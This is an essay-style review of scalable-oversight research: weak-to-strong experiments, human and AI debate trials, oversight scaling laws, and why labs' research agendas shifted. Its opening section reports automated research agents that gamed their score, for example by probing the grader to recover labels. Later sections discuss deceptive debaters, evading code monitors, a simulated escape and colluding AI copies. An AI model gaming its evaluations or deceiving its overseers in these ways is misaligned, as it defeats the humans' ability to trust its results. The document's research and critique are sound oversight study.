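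Two of the researchers had first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, the best of which reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, working 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that starting each agent in a different direction helped a great deal. Without this, the agents settled on similar ideas and reached a little under three times the human score.

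The comparison favoured the agents because they could invent methods, while the people tuned existing ones. The agents could also submit as many solutions as they liked to the server that calculated the PGR, so they were in effect adjusting their methods to the test. Results on new tasks are better evidence. The best method scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, still twice the human baseline. The second method the researchers tried on these tasks scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code.

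### No clear gain in production

Wen and colleagues then tried one of the ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. They recorded the strong model's own preferences before training, used these and other clues to estimate how likely each weak label was to be wrong, and corrected the labels accordingly. The result improved by half a percentage point, which could have been due to chance.

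Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method in its summary, but according to Wen and colleagues it had reached a PGR of 0.78 in the original experiment, well below the best method's score. The trial is therefore weak evidence about whether the best method would have worked. The immediate problem was that Sonnet 4's initial preferences on the production data were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers suspected they had asked for these preferences too crudely, by having the model pick A or B without reasoning. They also warned that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with.

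### Agents that gamed the score

Some agents raised the score without solving the problem. On mathematics, one found that the most common answer to a question was usually right, which let it ignore the weak supervisor. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others worked out the correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether their score rose. The researchers disqualified these solutions. They had not predicted the tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers tried to block the earlier ones.

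This happened on a problem that Anthropic had chosen because it has a single, objective measure of success, which most alignment research lacks. Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually train automated researchers to evaluate tasks without such a measure. In a follow-up, Anthropic had Claude train models to do better on public benchmarks for problems such as deception and sycophancy, where the agents again had a score to improve.

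## Debate experiments outside OpenAI, 2022 to 2026

Other groups kept working on debate while OpenAI concentrated on critiques and weak labels. Samuel Bowman, who worked at New York University (NYU) and Anthropic, co-wrote the papers on four of the main experiments between 2022 and 2024. DeepMind ran the broadest experiment, and Geoffrey Irving continued to develop the theory of debate at DeepMind and at the British government's AI institute.

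Most of these experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. On the hardest questions, most people who skimmed the story for 45 seconds chose a wrong answer, while people who took their time reading it chose the right one. In the debates, debaters who know the story each defend one of two answers before a judge who does not know it. This setup meets most of the conditions that Irving and Askell set in 2019 for a useful test question.

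One question is about the main concern of an alien ship. The right answer is that the ship wants to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer names bounty hunters instead. The writer who defended the wrong answer quoted the ship's worry about damaged passengers and argued that bounty hunters typically demand unharmed delivery. The opponent replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters. A judge who cannot open the story has to decide which writer to believe.

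### Two trials in which arguments did not help

The earliest of these trials was *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). The researchers hired 14 writers to defend right and wrong answers to questions about stories, using short arguments with one to three quotations. The judges, nearly 200 online workers, could look at the story and had 90 seconds to choose an answer. In some rounds they also saw the quotations, and in others they saw both the quotations and the arguments.

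In about half of the questions, one wrong answer had misled skimmers and also seemed to careful readers the most plausible alternative. Quotations helped the workers answer these questions, but adding arguments did not help further. The workers were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations, and 71.7% with quotations and arguments. Nearly a quarter of the workers who answered a survey said they distrusted the arguments and ignored them. The researchers thought the arguments might have failed because the two writers had worked independently and never responded to each other.

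Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, therefore had new writers write rebuttals to the original arguments. They also picked better judges and gave them up to five minutes per decision. The judges chose the right answer 74.8% of the time with the story and quotations, and 72.2% of the time when they also read the arguments and rebuttals. The difference was not statistically significant. The arguments still made no difference when the researchers changed the scoring so that abstaining was the judges' best choice unless they were at least 75% sure.

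These results are evidence against short exchanges for readers who can check the text themselves. They are weaker evidence about debate as a way to supervise AI, because a judge who can search the story has little need to rely on the debaters. The debate also ended after one rebuttal, so nobody could respond if that rebuttal was misleading.

### Human debaters and a lone consultant

The NYU group got a different result when it hid the story from judges and let them choose whether to continue the debate. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues recruited 19 people as debaters and judges, including 12 students from the university's debate team. In each round, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations that software checked against the story. The judge asked questions, stated how likely each answer was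 to be correct, and decided whether to continue.

Judges earned points according to the probability *p* they gave to the right answer at the end, with a small penalty for each of the *t* times they chose to continue:

$$\text{score} = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t$$

A penalty for extra rounds kept judges from prolonging a debate long enough to see most of the story. A judge who assigns 90% probability to the right answer gains from another round only if it raises that probability to at least about 93%.

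For comparison, the researchers introduced consultancy, in which one expert argues for an assigned answer and the judge can question that expert but hears no opponent. The assigned answer is wrong half the time. They designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which raters cannot tell true answers from false ones and a model learns to defend either equally well. A consultant could write twice as much per round as a debater, so that judges in both conditions could read the same amount.

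Judges were right in 84% of human debates and 74% of human consultancies. The debates were about a third shorter and revealed 3.5% of the story on average, compared with 5.8% for consultancies. Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time, often by leaving out the passage that would have exposed them. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to quote that passage.

When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 often repeated quotations and seldom engaged with its opponent's arguments, but it was also bad at arguing for wrong answers. Judges rejected the wrong answer in 87% of the consultancies in which GPT-4 defended it, and accepted the right answer in only 74% of those in which GPT-4 defended that. Michael and colleagues concluded that more skilled experts make debate more accurate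 and consultancy less accurate. That trend rests on only two levels of skill, and the researchers added the consultancies and the AI debaters partway through the project, when the group of participants had changed.

They did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem. But a few lines of text can settle a question about a story, whereas OpenAI's physics questions required chains of reasoning that a dishonest debater could extend.

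### Debaters trained or selected to win

Human debaters are only a substitute for AI that has learned to win debates. In autumn 2023, Anthropic described an attempt to train such AI debaters from its model Claude 2. Its earlier models had struggled to engage with an opponent, so each debater wrote only an opening statement. Another version of Claude 2 acted as judge and compared the two statements. The debater with the winning statement received a reward equal to the difference between the judge's scores for the two answers, and the other debater received a penalty of the same size. Meanwhile, the judge learned to predict the right answers to the training questions.

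On 500 new questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% before training to 77.7% after 50 steps. A judge trained on the same questions without seeing any arguments stayed at about 67%. The 73.1% and 77.7% figures are averages over the same range of debaters, so the improvement came from training the judge. Later versions of the debaters beat earlier ones, but debates between stronger debaters did not clearly lead to more accurate verdicts. The author thought that current models might be too weak to show the effect.

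A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found a clearer effect in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They made debaters more persuasive without training them. In the strongest version, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 arguments for each turn, and another model picked the one most likely to convince a judge. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive by this and similar methods, but more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate.

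This is the most encouraging result in the series. Training a model to win debates also makes it more persuasive, but here the selection helped the honest debater more than the dishonest one. That fits the hope Irving, Christiano and Amodei had in 2018 that lying would be harder than refuting a lie.

The table shows the tests with a hidden story. The questions and judges differ between studies, so the fairest comparisons are within a row.

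| Study | Experts | Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | Not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Anthropic | Claude 2, trained | Claude 2, trained | 67% | Not tested | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | AI | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

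An AI judge that could read the whole story reached 92.5%, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between a judge with no help and one with the text. Human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters, although Irving had come to consider such questions essential. When human judges chose the wrong answer after a debate, it was usually because the honest debater had picked poor quotations.

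Much of the benefit depended on the quotations. As in Anthropic's experiment, software marked each quotation as genuine or not. AI judges did worse when Khan and colleagues removed the quotations and left only the arguments, because the dishonest debater could then invent a different story. They did better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. In this test the arguments helped the dishonest side, and debate worked largely because two opponents searched the text for evidence. In a dispute about a transit plan, the equivalent would be a ridership table that both sides accept as genuine, but many disputes about a city's future have no such evidence.

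### Judges who can see everything

Hiding the story from the judge gives the debaters an advantage in information but not in skill. Future AI may instead have the same facts as the people supervising it but reason about them better. Khan and colleagues had tested this situation in smaller experiments, in which GPT-4 debated general knowledge and academic questions before Claude 2, a weaker model. Debate did not improve the judge's accuracy. The researchers suspected that Claude 2 was too poor at weighing arguments and recommended trying again with better models.

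Later that year DeepMind did so on a larger scale in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), which used nine sets of questions. For three sets, the researchers hid a text from the judge. Five sets covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, with nothing hidden, and one combined text with images. Gemini 1.5 Pro served as the debaters and consultants, and four models of different strength, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, served as judges.

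Debate beat consultancy in all three groups of tasks. When the judges couldn't see the text, debate also beat answering without help for every judge except the weakest, a small model called Gemma 7B. But all the judges did better still when they read the text themselves.

When judges had the same information as the debaters, debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly compared with answering alone and made no significant difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro. These two judges matter most because they were weaker than the debaters but strong enough to follow them. Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro both did worse after a debate than alone. Gemini 1.5 Pro was at least as capable as the debaters, so their arguments added nothing useful.

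Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates in which their strongest judge had chosen the wrong answer. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge had made a logical mistake of its own. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the opponent's argument, but the judge had not used that information. This differs from the problem of obfuscated arguments, where neither debater can find the flaw. Kenton and colleagues suggested that judges might need training, since companies mostly train models to answer questions, not to judge debates.

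### Why the results differ

Hiding the text from the judge explains the largest differences in results. A judge who knows nothing about the story can get evidence only from the debaters. In the NYU trials of 2022 and in most of DeepMind's tasks, the judge could work out an answer independently, and misleading arguments could lead the judge to abandon a good one.

The debaters' skill also matters, though the evidence for this is less consistent. Human experts and carefully selected GPT-4-Turbo arguments did better than ordinary GPT-4 debaters. At DeepMind, choosing the most persuasive of four arguments and extending debates from one round to three each barely changed the judge's accuracy. Stronger debating models led to somewhat better verdicts, mainly where the text was hidden from the judge. Except in Anthropic's brief experiment, none of the debaters in these studies had learned to attack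 an opponent through repeated play, although the original proposal relied on such training. Models trained to be honest may also argue badly for a false answer, which would make any method of catching lies seem more effective than it is.

The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. Suppose a judge accepts whatever a consultant says 90% of the time, true or false. With the standard rule that the consultant must defend the wrong answer in half of all cases, the judge is right 50% of the time. If the consultant can choose which answer to defend and chooses correctly in 84% of cases, as Gemini 1.5 Pro did when nothing was hidden, the same judge is right about 77% of the time:

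$$0.84\times 0.9 + 0.16\times 0.1 = 0.772$$

The judge has become no better at spotting errors. Beating the standard form of consultancy is therefore a weak test of debate, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledged. They would have considered it strong evidence for debate if debate had clearly outperformed a judge working alone, but it did so only when the text was hidden from the judge.

The DeepMind researchers also compared debate with open consultancy, in which the AI picks its own answer. Judges tended to follow the open consultant whether it was right or wrong. In an open debate, where an opponent attacked the chosen answer, judges accepted slightly fewer right answers and far fewer wrong ones. Bowman and colleagues had tested something similar to open consultancy at Anthropic in 2022, and found that people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did better than the assistant did alone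 and better than they did without it.

That may be a poor tradeoff for a chatbot user who wants one good answer, if the AI is usually right. In training, it matters more that judges catch wrong answers, because approving whatever answer the model already gives does nothing to correct its mistakes.

### How success changes with the gap in ability

These experiments mostly compared a few fixed pairs of debaters and judges. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked how the outcome changes as AI improves. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer, the Guard, and a system trying to get past it, the Houdini. Each model received a separate Elo rating for each role. Elo ratings come from chess, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. If the Guard has rating *G* and the Houdini has rating *H*, the Guard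 wins with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1+10^{(H-G)/400}}$$

The Guard has a 50% chance of winning when the ratings are equal and about a 9% chance when its rating is 400 points lower. The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. They expected skill at a game to be flat for models too weak to play it, then rise in a straight line with general ability, and level off once a model plays as well as anyone can.

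In debate, the judge was the Guard and the debaters were the Houdinis. Judges with more general ability did better on three of the four question sets, while debaters' ratings stayed about the same as their ability increased. In a game where one model hid malicious code and another looked for it, general ability helped the attackers more than the defenders. The researchers also tested models in the party game Mafia and in a simulated escape from an AI company.

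Their calculation also covers several rounds of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next round. Adding steps makes each one easier, but every step must succeed. Suppose the trusted model is 400 points behind the target in general ability, but the game gives overseers a 300-point advantage. A single step succeeds 36% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 64% of the time, and both succeed 41% of the time. With three steps, the overall chance falls to 38%. Without the 300-point advantage, one step is best, but it succeeds only 9% of the time.

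From their measurements of each game, the researchers estimated the chance of success at a gap of 400 points as 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for hidden code and 9.4% for the simulated escape. All four fell as the gap grew.

Debate comes out well ahead, but a judge who guesses between two sides is right half the time, so 51.7% is a poor result for anyone who wants to rely on debate. The estimate also depends on straight lines fitted to early-2025 models, and it assumes that a model that has passed one round can be trusted to oversee the next. Engels and colleagues assumed that debaters oppose each other, and left out the possibility of two copies of a capable AI cooperating to deceive the judge.

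### What a safety case would have to assume

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In May 2025, the UK AI Security Institute sketched one for an AI that has learned honesty through debate. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, this safety case requires debate to provide a trustworthy reward and makes further assumptions about convergence, exploration and obfuscated arguments.

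Training converges when it gets close to the point where neither debater can improve by changing strategy. The theoretical guarantees for debate apply only near that point, so they do not cover the models in these experiments. Most of the models were never trained as debaters, and Anthropic stopped training after 50 steps.

Exploration means the debaters try enough strategies during training to find the important ones. Michael and colleagues explain how this could fail if the debaters start as models that are honest and reluctant to deceive. Some effective lies may then never come up in training, and a more capable model might discover them later, when no honest debater has learned how to respond.

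The institute was therefore describing a research programme, and nobody can yet fill in the argument for a real system. The argument is useful because it shows which gaps matter. A higher score on QuALITY, for example, would support the claim about the reward but would not test the assumptions about training.

### Debate as a source of reward

In May 2026, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested the claim about the reward directly. A strong model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defended its solution. A second copy of that model, the critic, agreed or disagreed and gave reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The judge saw the whole problem, so the debaters had no hidden text to reveal. Neither debater had to defend a position it did not hold, which made the comparison with consultancy fairer than in most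 earlier work.

The researchers measured accuracy with macro-F1, which averages a judge's scores for recognising correct solutions and incorrect ones, so a judge who approves everything scores badly.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points |
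| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points, not significant |

In the three successful pairings, judges approved fewer wrong solutions without rejecting many more correct ones. This kind of improvement is more useful for training, because approving a wrong solution teaches the model to produce more like it. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen model was about half as large but still significant.

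The researchers found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge summarised the objection as one more opinion instead of testing it. DeepMind's logic judges seem to have made a similar mistake when they overlooked flaws that a debater had pointed out. With only five pairings, the researchers could not fully separate the effects of these conditions from general differences in ability.

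They also removed the rebuttals and found no measurable change. A single critique gave almost all of the benefit, so in this test debate worked much like the AI-written critiques that OpenAI had turned to in 2022. Rebuttals might still matter during training, when a critic could learn to make misleading objections. The researchers measured only how accurate the reward would be and did not train a model on it. They chose tasks that a program can check, and it is unknown whether the result extends to work such as a transit plan.

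### Irving and Yudkowsky on superintelligence

In August 2026, Irving and Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed their disagreements for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference. Irving was by then chief scientist at Resolution, a new organisation. According to gustaf (2026), in *Transcript*, they began by stating beliefs they thought the other would reject, and used the height of a hand to show how strongly they disagreed. Yudkowsky's first was that today's human institutions, or anything close to them, cannot align superintelligence. Irving signalled strong disagreement. They then discussed how Resolution hopes to make a difference, followed by scalable oversight in depth.

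Yudkowsky objected to amplification in 2018 on the grounds that good people who each handle a small part of a process cannot ensure that the whole is good. The same objection applies to debate. If a judge settles a dispute about one table in a transit plan, the verdict is evidence about the whole plan only if the rules of debate reliably connect the two, and the judge cannot check that they do. A superintelligent debater might also know the judge's weaknesses far better than any human or current AI does. People cannot test debate against such a debater before one exists, so success with weaker models may give them false confidence.

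Irving argues for debate while accepting that the judge may be far weaker than the debaters. If lies are harder to defend than to refute, making both debaters stronger helps the honest one, as it did in Khan and colleagues' experiment, and the judge's task can stay small. Irving and his colleagues have also used theory to look for debate rules that work against debaters that experiments cannot yet include, and one result is prover-estimator debate.

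Both arguments depend on what happens when the debaters reason far better than the judge. In the experiments so far, the debaters had read a story the judge had not, or were somewhat more capable than the judge. Kenton and colleagues called it a key uncertainty whether people will be able to follow and accurately judge the arguments of superhuman AI.

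## Why the agendas changed without a decisive failure

While other groups tested debate, people outside OpenAI had to guess why the company's published work had moved on. In July 2023, two of the researchers involved explained why in a discussion of the Superalignment announcement on LessWrong, a forum popular with alignment researchers. In that discussion, *Linkpost introducing superalignment*, a commenter observed that interest in amplification and debate outside OpenAI had declined over the previous three years. The decline coincided with Barnes and Christiano's report on obfuscated arguments, which the commenter suggested had made people less optimistic. Another possibility was that people had left the two methods to OpenAI and DeepMind and turned to more neglected ideas.

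Jan Leike replied that OpenAI planned to continue with these methods. He did not understand why obfuscated arguments had changed many people's minds so much. He thought there had never been good reason to expect amplification, debate or recursive reward modelling to keep working no matter how capable AI became. His best guess was that few people wanted to run more toy tasks or more trials with only human debaters, and that language models had not been good enough for much beyond writing critiques. OpenAI had tried "a little bit in the early days of GPT-4". He added that most people working on these methods rarely posted on the forum.

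Paul Christiano, who had left OpenAI two years earlier, thought neither amplification nor debate would scale indefinitely without major conceptual progress, and that obfuscated arguments were a big part of the obstacle. But he saw little sign that obfuscated arguments were a practical problem for systems modestly better than people, and he did not think they were a major reason for most researchers' choice of projects. He believed decomposition was a core part of every laboratory's default approach. His main regret was that working on it with GPT-3 had been premature.

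Both men had helped invent these methods and had reasons to describe them favorably. Still, neither thought the theoretical problem had driven the change, and this is some evidence that it hadn't, because they disagreed about how serious the problem was.

### Six explanations

The exchange and the dates suggest six explanations, which could all be true. Researchers gave some of them, and the others are inferences from the order of events.

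| Explanation | Stated or inferred | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|---|
| A theoretical obstacle | Suggested by the commenter; Leike and Christiano disagreed | Work falls off after December 2020, and the people who know the problem best stop first |
| Models too weak for the method | Stated by Leike and Christiano | Researchers use the simplest version that works and return to the others as models improve |
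| Easier experiments elsewhere | Partly stated by Leike | New projects have a working system and a score to improve |
| Departures | Inferred | Work stops when people leave and resumes where they go |
| A nearer target | Stated by Leike as a reason not to worry about the obstacle | The goal changes before the methods do |
| Absorption into ordinary practice | Stated by Christiano | The technique survives under other names |

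### The theoretical obstacle

Barnes and Christiano published their report in December 2020, and Barnes had stopped working on debate by April 2021. That timing is consistent with a decisive failure having changed the agendas, but much of the other evidence is not. Christiano had concluded by early 2018 that amplification needed more fundamental ingredients, before OpenAI published its papers on either method. OpenAI's 2021 book summaries relied on decomposition, and its August 2022 plan still included debate and amplification. Geoffrey Irving had raised the general problem years before the trials, but he kept working on debate and looked for rules that would avoid the problem.

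The obstacle shaped Christiano's work in 2023, since he was looking for the missing theory. It may also have discouraged people outside the laboratories, as the commenter suspected, but nobody in the exchange offered evidence of this beyond an impression.

### Models that could not debate

There is better evidence that the models were too weak, and some of it comes from other groups. In an experiment at New York University, judges did no better with GPT-4 debaters than with a single GPT-4 consultant. Michael and colleagues thought the model might not yet argue or deceive as well as people, or that they had not worked hard enough on its instructions. OpenAI also chose the method that required the least capability from its models. Leike told the AXRP podcast that a critique model was the simplest kind of assistant, one step up from plain RLHF. By 2026, models had improved enough for a critic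 to help the weaker judge in three of five pairings.

The weakness of the models cannot explain why OpenAI stopped its trials with human debaters, because those trials were a way to study judges without waiting for better AI. It also does not explain why OpenAI extended its work on critiques in 2024, when Khan and colleagues got good results from debates between copies of GPT-4-Turbo. Supporters of this explanation can use it to excuse any failure unless they say how good a model would have to be for a failure to count against the method.

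### Easier experiments elsewhere

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike wrote that many problems become much more tractable once researchers have a basic system that works, even if only barely, and a way to measure whether a change is an improvement. He thought conceptual work lacked such a measure. The best substitute, in his view, was whether other researchers believed there had been progress, and they mostly disagreed.

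OpenAI's later projects met both conditions. Researchers could count the flaws that people found with a critic's help, or calculate how much of a performance gap a student model recovered. In the physics debates, by contrast, every new rule required more trials with people. Leike told AXRP that one of his team's main bets was to turn computing power into alignment, for example by having a model write many critiques and keeping the best. The team had only about 20 people but expected plenty of computing power. That may explain why it did not return to human debaters, although this preference dates from years after those trials ended.

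Leike did not say that he chose critiques over debate for this reason, so the link is an inference. Debate between models can also be scored by how often the judge is right, and it can use as much computing power as researchers want to give it. Not everyone looked for experiments that were easy to run, either. The NYU group spent February to August 2023 collecting debates between people.

### People who left

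Nobody in the exchange mentioned departures, but researchers who left did take their methods with them. Irving took debate to DeepMind, and Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner took weak-to-strong generalization to Anthropic, which had also trained debaters. Christiano moved from experiments to mathematics, which worried some observers. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* calls him the field's most respected researcher in most circles but expresses strong scepticism about his new work, which it describes as an attempt to solve alignment with elaborate proofs.

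The order of events within OpenAI fits that explanation less well. Barnes and Christiano were still writing about debate about a year after Irving had moved to DeepMind, and Barnes then stopped working on it while still at OpenAI. Researchers also leave because an employer has lost interest in their work, and the dates alone don't show whether the loss of interest came before or after the departures.

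### A nearer target

In his 2022 essay, Leike says that he too had pictured a once-and-for-all solution to alignment until the rise of large language models changed his mind. His more modest goal of an automated researcher explains why he could accept a known theoretical limit, since a method that fails on some very long arguments may still be good enough for judging a proposal for the next experiment.

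The more modest goal does not explain Leike's choice of method, because a lower bar is also easier for debate and amplification to meet. His method also predates the goal. Leike proposed recursive reward modelling in 2018, and OpenAI published its critique experiment two months before the plan that set out the goal.

### Decomposition under other names

Christiano's claim about the laboratories rests on their incentives. Everyone who builds AI is interested in decomposition because it is a way to turn more computing power into better answers. He therefore thought it reasonable to ask whether alignment researchers could leave it to others. Decomposition also benefits from large models, so he saw less reason to emphasise it outside the laboratories. He still thought the safety of AI would depend heavily on how well people did decomposition.

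OpenAI's work gives some support for this. The company presented its book summarization work first as amplification and later as recursive reward modelling. In the AXRP interview, Leike described a newer project in which people gave feedback on every step of a mathematical solution. A reward model trained on that feedback worked much better than a signal based only on the final answer, though he thought it very unclear whether this advantage would last. He also imagined an automated researcher that would do many small, self-contained tasks, with a general recipe for combining them.

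All of these split up work or its evaluation, but none uses the imitation training that defined amplification in 2018. So there is fair evidence that decomposition in the broad sense survived, but little evidence that amplification did. Counting every system that works in steps as amplification would make it impossible to show that a laboratory had dropped it.

### Two groups and their negative results

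The NYU group is a useful comparison because it continued its research on debate after publishing two negative results in 2022. Parrish and colleagues used the first, from April, to suggest improvements to the set-up. In the October study, which added rebuttals, they also checked whether the writers were simply bad at arguing. Two people rated a sample of the arguments from 1 to 10, and the average was above 7. The researchers concluded that debate was not a helpful format for reading comprehension, but left open that it might help with highly technical tasks.

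That same autumn, the group was already running pilots for its next experiment, in which the judges could not see the story. In November 2023, 13 months after the unfavourable conclusion about reading comprehension, Michael and colleagues reported that debate between people had helped such judges.

OpenAI shifted its emphasis away from debate without having published such a failure. In these two cases, a published negative result was neither necessary nor sufficient for a change of direction.

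Unpublished results may have mattered more. Leike mentioned the early trial with GPT-4, and he told AXRP about a pilot in which people who could not program used an assistant to look for problems in code but "didn't even know how to ask the right questions". Either experience could have discouraged the team. The two groups also had different options. After a failure, debate specialists can redesign the debate, while a laboratory with several lines of work can spend more time on another one.

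The NYU group treated a negative result as evidence against a particular set-up and as a guide to what to change. The 2023 study encouraged the same attitude. Michael and colleagues traced 46% of the wrong verdicts in human debates to an honest debater who had missed an important argument or quotation. In a third of the wrong verdicts, the judge had ended the debate too early. Supporters of debate can see these errors as problems to fix, though sceptics can ask how many fixes should be allowed before the results count against debate itself.

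### Lakatos on research programmes

Imre Lakatos argued in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* that scientists rarely test a theory in isolation. They work within a research programme, which has a hard core of claims that its members refuse to give up and a protective belt of other assumptions that they adjust when a prediction fails. If a planet strays from its expected orbit, a Newtonian looks for an unseen planet before doubting the law of gravity.

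Debate's central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Researchers can change other parts of the setup, such as the number of turns, what the judge can read, and how skilled the debaters are, without giving up that claim. OpenAI's team did this each time it wrote a new rule for its physics debates, and the NYU group did it when it hid the story from the judge. Amplification's central claim is that a person working with several copies of a model can do better than one copy.

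This could be used to justify stubbornness, which Lakatos tried to prevent by judging programmes on what their adjustments achieve. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, a programme is progressive if its new versions make surprising predictions and some of these come true, and degenerating if it stops making such predictions or they keep failing. By this standard, debate has some support, since more persuasive debaters helped the judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment, as debate's inventors had hoped, though the effect was much weaker at DeepMind. Amplification has less support, because Ought's trials did not settle whether people can break hard questions into parts.

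Lakatos also thought that experiments become decisive only in hindsight. In his account, physicists came to see Michelson and Morley's experiment as a refutation of the aether only after a long period in which Einstein's programme advanced and the older one did not. As late as 1925, the president of the American Physical Society announced "overwhelming evidence" for the aether, but his audience stayed with Einstein. On this view, a programme is defeated by a rival that does better. Researchers have not yet shown that any rival to debate or amplification can supervise work people cannot check, so even after a very bad result, supporters of the two methods would have no obviously better programme to adopt.

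Lakatos takes an example from chemistry of a research programme that was abandoned too early. In 1815 William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers, and he blamed the many exceptions on impure samples. Chemists spent decades purifying their samples, and in 1860 one of them, Jean Stas, concluded that the idea was baseless and gave it up. Half a century later, Ernest Rutherford's school realised that chemically identical atoms can differ in weight. Chlorine's atomic weight is about 35.5 because chlorine is a mixture of atoms that weigh about 35 and 37. Lakatos remarked that setbacks lead most scientists to leave for programmes that offer "cheaper successes", but that their leaving does not refute the programme they abandon. Similarly, a laboratory that turns from debate to critiques in search of easier successes has not thereby refuted debate.

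### The case for moving on early

Stas's case can also support the other side. He was wrong about the elements, but chemical purification could never have separated those atoms, so persisting would have wasted his remaining years. Christiano's regret about GPT-3 is similar. A researcher who persists with tools that are too crude gets failures that nobody can interpret, as Ought found when it could not tell whether the task or the method was at fault. A small team with a four-year deadline had good reason to work on something else.

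Leike had also never committed to one method, so he could put one aside without deciding that it didn't work. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he said that the proposals for scalable oversight were still only ideas, that nobody knew how well they worked, and that he wanted to build prototypes and find out. In July 2023 he told AXRP that his team intended to try all the techniques and compare them, whereas other laboratories had favourites.

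Moving on early carries a risk, because immature tools often improve when somebody keeps using them. Leike's 2022 essay gives two examples. Generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network makes images and another tries to detect the fakes, at first worked only on very small datasets, and many researchers spent several years making them reliable. Leike had also thought it reasonably likely that RLHF would not work, and it needed many rounds of adjustment before it did. Lakatos similarly complained that Prout's followers lacked the courage and imagination to try separating the elements with powerful centrifuges. Moving on early is therefore a safer policy for one laboratory than for a whole field. The field was lucky that Irving and the NYU group kept working on debate.

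Lakatos had no rule for when scientists should abandon a research programme. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his friend Paul Feyerabend objected that if scientists must abandon degenerating programmes, they will end some that would have recovered, but if they may continue as long as they like, the standard forbids nothing. Lakatos answered that his standard was for appraising programmes, not for advising scientists. He did ask people who persist with a struggling programme to admit its failures openly, and it seems reasonable to ask the same of people who leave one.

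### The cost of leaving no verdict

OpenAI published no paper explaining what it had concluded about amplification or debate, and outsiders came up with their own explanations. The commenter in July 2023 had a plausible theory based on dates, but two of the people best placed to know disagreed with much of it. Without that chance exchange, the theory might have become the accepted history.

People also judged amplification by a technical result they could not examine. Barnes and Christiano wrote that amplification shared debate's weakness, but the explanation they planned never appeared where readers could find it. Leike complained in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that the report gave no argument for the claim, and described only how the problem might affect the version of amplification that relies on decomposition.

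The lack of verdicts on whether methods worked also makes the record look better than it is. In the July 2023 discussion, Christiano observed that Leike's good news included some things Christiano would have strongly expected to work, and that Leike didn't list what had not worked well yet. The early debate trial with GPT-4 was one of the things that had not worked well. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the debaters were asked to do, how they failed, or whether a better model would have helped.

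The commenter asked whether laboratories should have much stronger theoretical foundations before they try to build a human-level alignment researcher in four years, and felt that in practice sceptics had to make the case against such plans. Leike had written that the burden of proof is always on showing that a new system is sufficiently aligned. But sceptics can hardly judge whether a laboratory has met that burden if it doesn't disclose its failed attempts.

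Silence can be useful, because a firm verdict in October 2022 that debate does not help readers might have discouraged the people who showed a year later that it can. A short note would avoid this if it recorded what the researchers had tried, with which model, why they stopped and what would make them try again. It would also help with a problem Leike described on AXRP. Laboratories that work separately may avoid groupthink, but they risk repeating each other's work, and their researchers tend to distrust techniques that someone else invented.

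### What a decisive experiment would need

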